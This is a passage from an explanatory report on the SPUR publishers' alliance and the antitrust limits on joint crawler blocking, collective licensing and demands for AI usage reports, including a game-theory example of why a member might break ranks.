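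Agreeing on a common price would be the clearest breach of competition law. American judges would not accept as an excuse that AI companies are far richer than newspapers or that democracy needs journalism. Sharing price information is less clear-cut. US courts usually look at the effects, while European authorities treat an exchange of future pricing plans between competitors as a restriction by object, meaning they don't have to prove that it harmed competition. Any publisher may use the figure The Wall Street Journal reported for Amazon's fee, because it is already public.

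### Blocking crawlers together

Coordinated blocking is the part of SPUR's strategy most likely to conflict with competition law. In Digiday's account of the coalition's logic, no single publisher can force OpenAI or Google to accept its terms, but dozens "moving in lockstep on blocks, telemetry and licensing standards might". If the publishers agreed to block together, AI companies could call it a boycott.

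In the 1930s, American dress designers in the Fashion Originators' Guild refused to sell to shops that stocked copies of their designs. The Supreme Court held the boycott illegal in 1941, and said it would have been illegal even if the copying had broken the law. So the publishers could not defend a joint boycott just by proving that OpenAI had infringed their copyrights.

A 1990 Supreme Court decision is even closer to the publishers' situation. Lawyers in Washington, D.C. who represented poor defendants had agreed to stop taking new cases until the city raised their fees. Many people agreed that the fees were too low, but the Court treated the boycott as price-fixing. An agreement among publishers to block every AI company until it paid would be hard to distinguish from that boycott.

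Publishers have some room to adopt narrower rules together. In 1985 the Supreme Court said that judges should not automatically condemn a joint refusal to deal when the group lacks market power and can plausibly argue that the refusal helps competition. A joint rule against crawlers that hide their identity might qualify, because it protects websites and leaves companies that identify their crawlers free to negotiate.

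Each publisher may also block anyone it likes, provided it decides alone. David Buttle predicted that AI companies which refuse to report usage will lose access to the best journalism. That outcome would be lawful if members each decided separately to block those companies, and risky if they promised one another to do so. A supplier can produce much the same result without any agreement between publishers. Aspen Digital noted that Cloudflare planned to block AI training and agent crawlers by default from 15 September 2026 on pages that carry advertisements, while still allowing search indexing. SPUR planned to send members recommendations based on its tests of defences against scrapers. Advice on which AI company to shut out would be much closer to a boycott than advice on which defences work.

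SPUR also has to be careful about turning publishers away. In 1945 the Supreme Court ruled against the Associated Press, now one of SPUR's founding members, over bylaws that let its members keep competing newspapers out. The Guardian Media Group director who welcomed the alliance in CJR's *To Survive the AI Age, Publishers Are Finally Working Together* (2026) questioned in March whether it should accept The Washington Post, because the Post's owner, Jeff Bezos, draws part of his wealth from the AI economy. The Post announced in November that it was joining, so SPUR has avoided this problem in its case.

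### The RSL Collective

The RSL Collective is attempting collective licensing, which SPUR has ruled out. Its parent organisation offers a standard, Really Simple Licensing, for stating licence terms in a file that crawlers can read. A publisher that posts the file can also join the collective, which plans to sell AI companies a blanket licence to all its members' work for a single price. Members can withdraw particular content or opt out of a licence with a particular AI company. The Reuters Institute put the collective's membership at about 1,500 media organisations, including newspapers, Reddit and Wikipedia, and reported that the licensing plan was not yet active and members were still reviewing it.

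Competing publishers may be able to charge a single price for their work despite the Sherman Act's ban on price-fixing. In 1979 the Supreme Court declined to treat blanket licences for songs as illegal in themselves, partly because broadcasters could not practically negotiate with thousands of songwriters, and partly because each songwriter could still license separately. The RSL Collective could make both arguments about small websites. The first is weaker for the Times, since an AI company can license the paper's whole archive with one contract.

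The Guardian and the Associated Press are founding members of SPUR, and Doug Leeds, co-founder of the RSL Collective, says they also belong to the collective. The two projects fit together reasonably well, because an RSL file sets out the terms before a crawler takes an article and SPUR's standard covers the records afterwards.

Publishers that negotiate together still need companies willing to buy licences. The Danish publishers' joint organisation has interim licences with five search engines, including Google and Bing, for the snippets they show. But it has had less success with AI companies, and its chief executive says many technology companies decline to join voluntary mediation or arbitration.

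### Asking for new laws

American publishers have more freedom when they lobby together. The Supreme Court has held since 1961 that competitors do not break the Sherman Act by jointly asking the government for a law, even one that would hurt their rivals. Stanciuc reported that about 300 publishers urged Congress in September 2026 to ban disguised AI bots that scrape their sites. A statute could bind AI companies that would never accept a voluntary standard. A ban on disguises would make each publisher's own blocks more effective, which could strengthen its position in negotiations, though it would not force anyone to buy a licence.

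The White House's suggestion that Congress consider collective licensing systems would address the antitrust problem more directly. Congress has considered a similar measure, the Journalism Competition and Preservation Act, which would have let news publishers bargain jointly with the largest technology platforms. A Senate committee approved it in 2022, but it never became law. The committee's version excluded publishers with 1,500 or more full-time employees, so the Times could not have used it. An exemption would also be less useful under the White House's approach, which leaves the courts to decide when an AI company needs a licence. If Judge Stein finds that training is fair use, AI companies would not need to buy permission to train, even if publishers could bargain over it together.

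Courts and regulators can also give publishers bargaining power without waiting for Congress. *A Roadmap for a Monopolization Case Against Google* (Singh and Scott Morton, 2025) considers limited collective bargaining and payment rates set by a judge or regulator among the possible remedies if Google has abused its power over publishers. On 3 June 2026, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority imposed rules on Google's dealings with publishers, according to CREATe's *New working paper* (2026). The authority had earlier proposed letting publishers keep their content out of features such as AI Overviews. British editors and chief executives also asked the prime minister in October to back an AI transparency bill, according to *Guardian and Sun agree on ban for deceptive AI bots* (Tobitt, 2026).

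### Why a publisher might break ranks

Until a law compels AI companies to report usage, SPUR needs each member to insist on it individually, but each has a reason to leave that to the others. Suppose ten newspapers publish similar national news and an AI developer wants to avoid sending usage reports. The table uses invented figures to show one newspaper's yearly income from the developer.

| This newspaper's choice | The other nine insist on reports | The other nine give way |
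|---|---|---|
| Insists on reports | $3 million | Nothing |
| Gives way | $5 million | $1 million |

If all ten newspapers insist on the reports, the developer has to accept, and each newspaper earns $3 million. If only one drops the demand, it earns $5 million, because the developer can get the news from it and will pay extra to avoid the reports. If nine drop the demand, the developer has plenty of news and pays the tenth nothing. Each newspaper therefore earns more by dropping the demand, whatever the others do, so all ten drop it and earn $1 million each.

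A binding promise to hold out would solve the problem, but it would also be an agreement among competitors to refuse to deal. So SPUR's members have to decide separately and trust one another to take the same position.

Earlier alliances give little reason for confidence. The New York Times Company, Gannett, Hearst and Tribune set up an online advertising network called quadrantOne in 2008 and closed it in 2013. Alessandro De Zanche, a consultant and former News UK executive, told Digiday that publishers' advertising alliances had ended up as one of dozens of sales channels. Ad buyers could reach the same readers elsewhere, much as the developer in the example can get the same news elsewhere.

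De Zanche thinks SPUR differs from earlier efforts because it is about permission (who may use publishers' work and on what terms) rather than price. He adds that lawyers, editors and chief executives are now in charge, whereas advertising technologists ran the earlier efforts. Permission and price are less separate than he suggests, since sellers also withhold permission to get a higher price. But the distinction does affect the temptation in the table. A developer will pay a publisher no more to drop a demand than meeting that demand would cost. Usage reports should cost a developer less than a much higher fee would, so a publisher has less to gain by dropping its demand for them. This is true only if the developer objects more to the work of reporting than to what the reports would reveal. A company that has been using far more journalism than publishers realise might pay a great deal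 to avoid disclosing it.

Members' contracts with AI companies will be the best test of SPUR. Apple will pay some members for news in Siri AI. It would be a bad sign for SPUR if they accepted Apple's own usage figures, although they may have agreed most of the terms before SPUR released version 1.0 in October. Renewals in 2027 would be a fairer test. SPUR could publish the share of its members' new AI contracts that require its reports, without names or prices. The most convincing evidence would be a member turning down a good offer because the buyer would not report usage. If members signed without requiring reports while urging others to insist on them, that would support the sceptics.

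### What the Times adds, and where its interests differ

The Times can reduce the temptation for other publishers to accept deals without reports. An AI company that has to build a reporting system to get the Times's articles has little reason to pay a smaller newspaper extra to go without reports. This works only if the Times insists on reports, and its SPUR membership doesn't require it to.

The Times's arrival may also have encouraged other publishers to join. The Washington Post announced its membership on 10 November, and DMGT had joined the board by 18 November. The Post's executive editor, Matt Murray, had defended his paper's agreement with a technology company and, minutes later, said that publishers' solo deals with such companies "have not helped the industry", according to an item from The Media Stack that White (2026) reproduced in *Washington Post Joins Spur and Nears Breakeven*.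 But SPUR was already growing quickly before October and had held more than 150 meetings with prospective members by August, so these publishers might have joined without the Times.

The Times has learned things from the lawsuit that SPUR could use, especially about how AI companies store and search their records. Other members probably cannot see much of this information, because the public filings are heavily redacted. The lawsuit could also complicate SPUR's talks with OpenAI, which were continuing in August. OpenAI's staff may speak less freely to a coalition that includes the company's best-known opponent in court.

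A settlement would divide the Times from other members more seriously. A ruling that AI companies need licences would help most members, but the Times might gain more from a large payment and a contract with OpenAI. If it settled, the other News Plaintiffs could carry on, but without the plaintiff that has more than half of the articles in the case. The Times would have no duty to ask SPUR first, and the newspaper's directors would have good reason to accept a generous enough offer.

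The Amazon licence creates a less obvious conflict between members. If Amazon uses the Times's articles less than expected, accurate usage reports could weaken the paper's bargaining position at renewal, so the Times may be less eager for them than a local site that is paid nothing now. Members also differ over the unit of payment, since a fee per article favours the Times's large archive, while payment per use may suit a small local site better. A common reporting format can work with both methods, but SPUR will face more difficulty if it recommends one of them.
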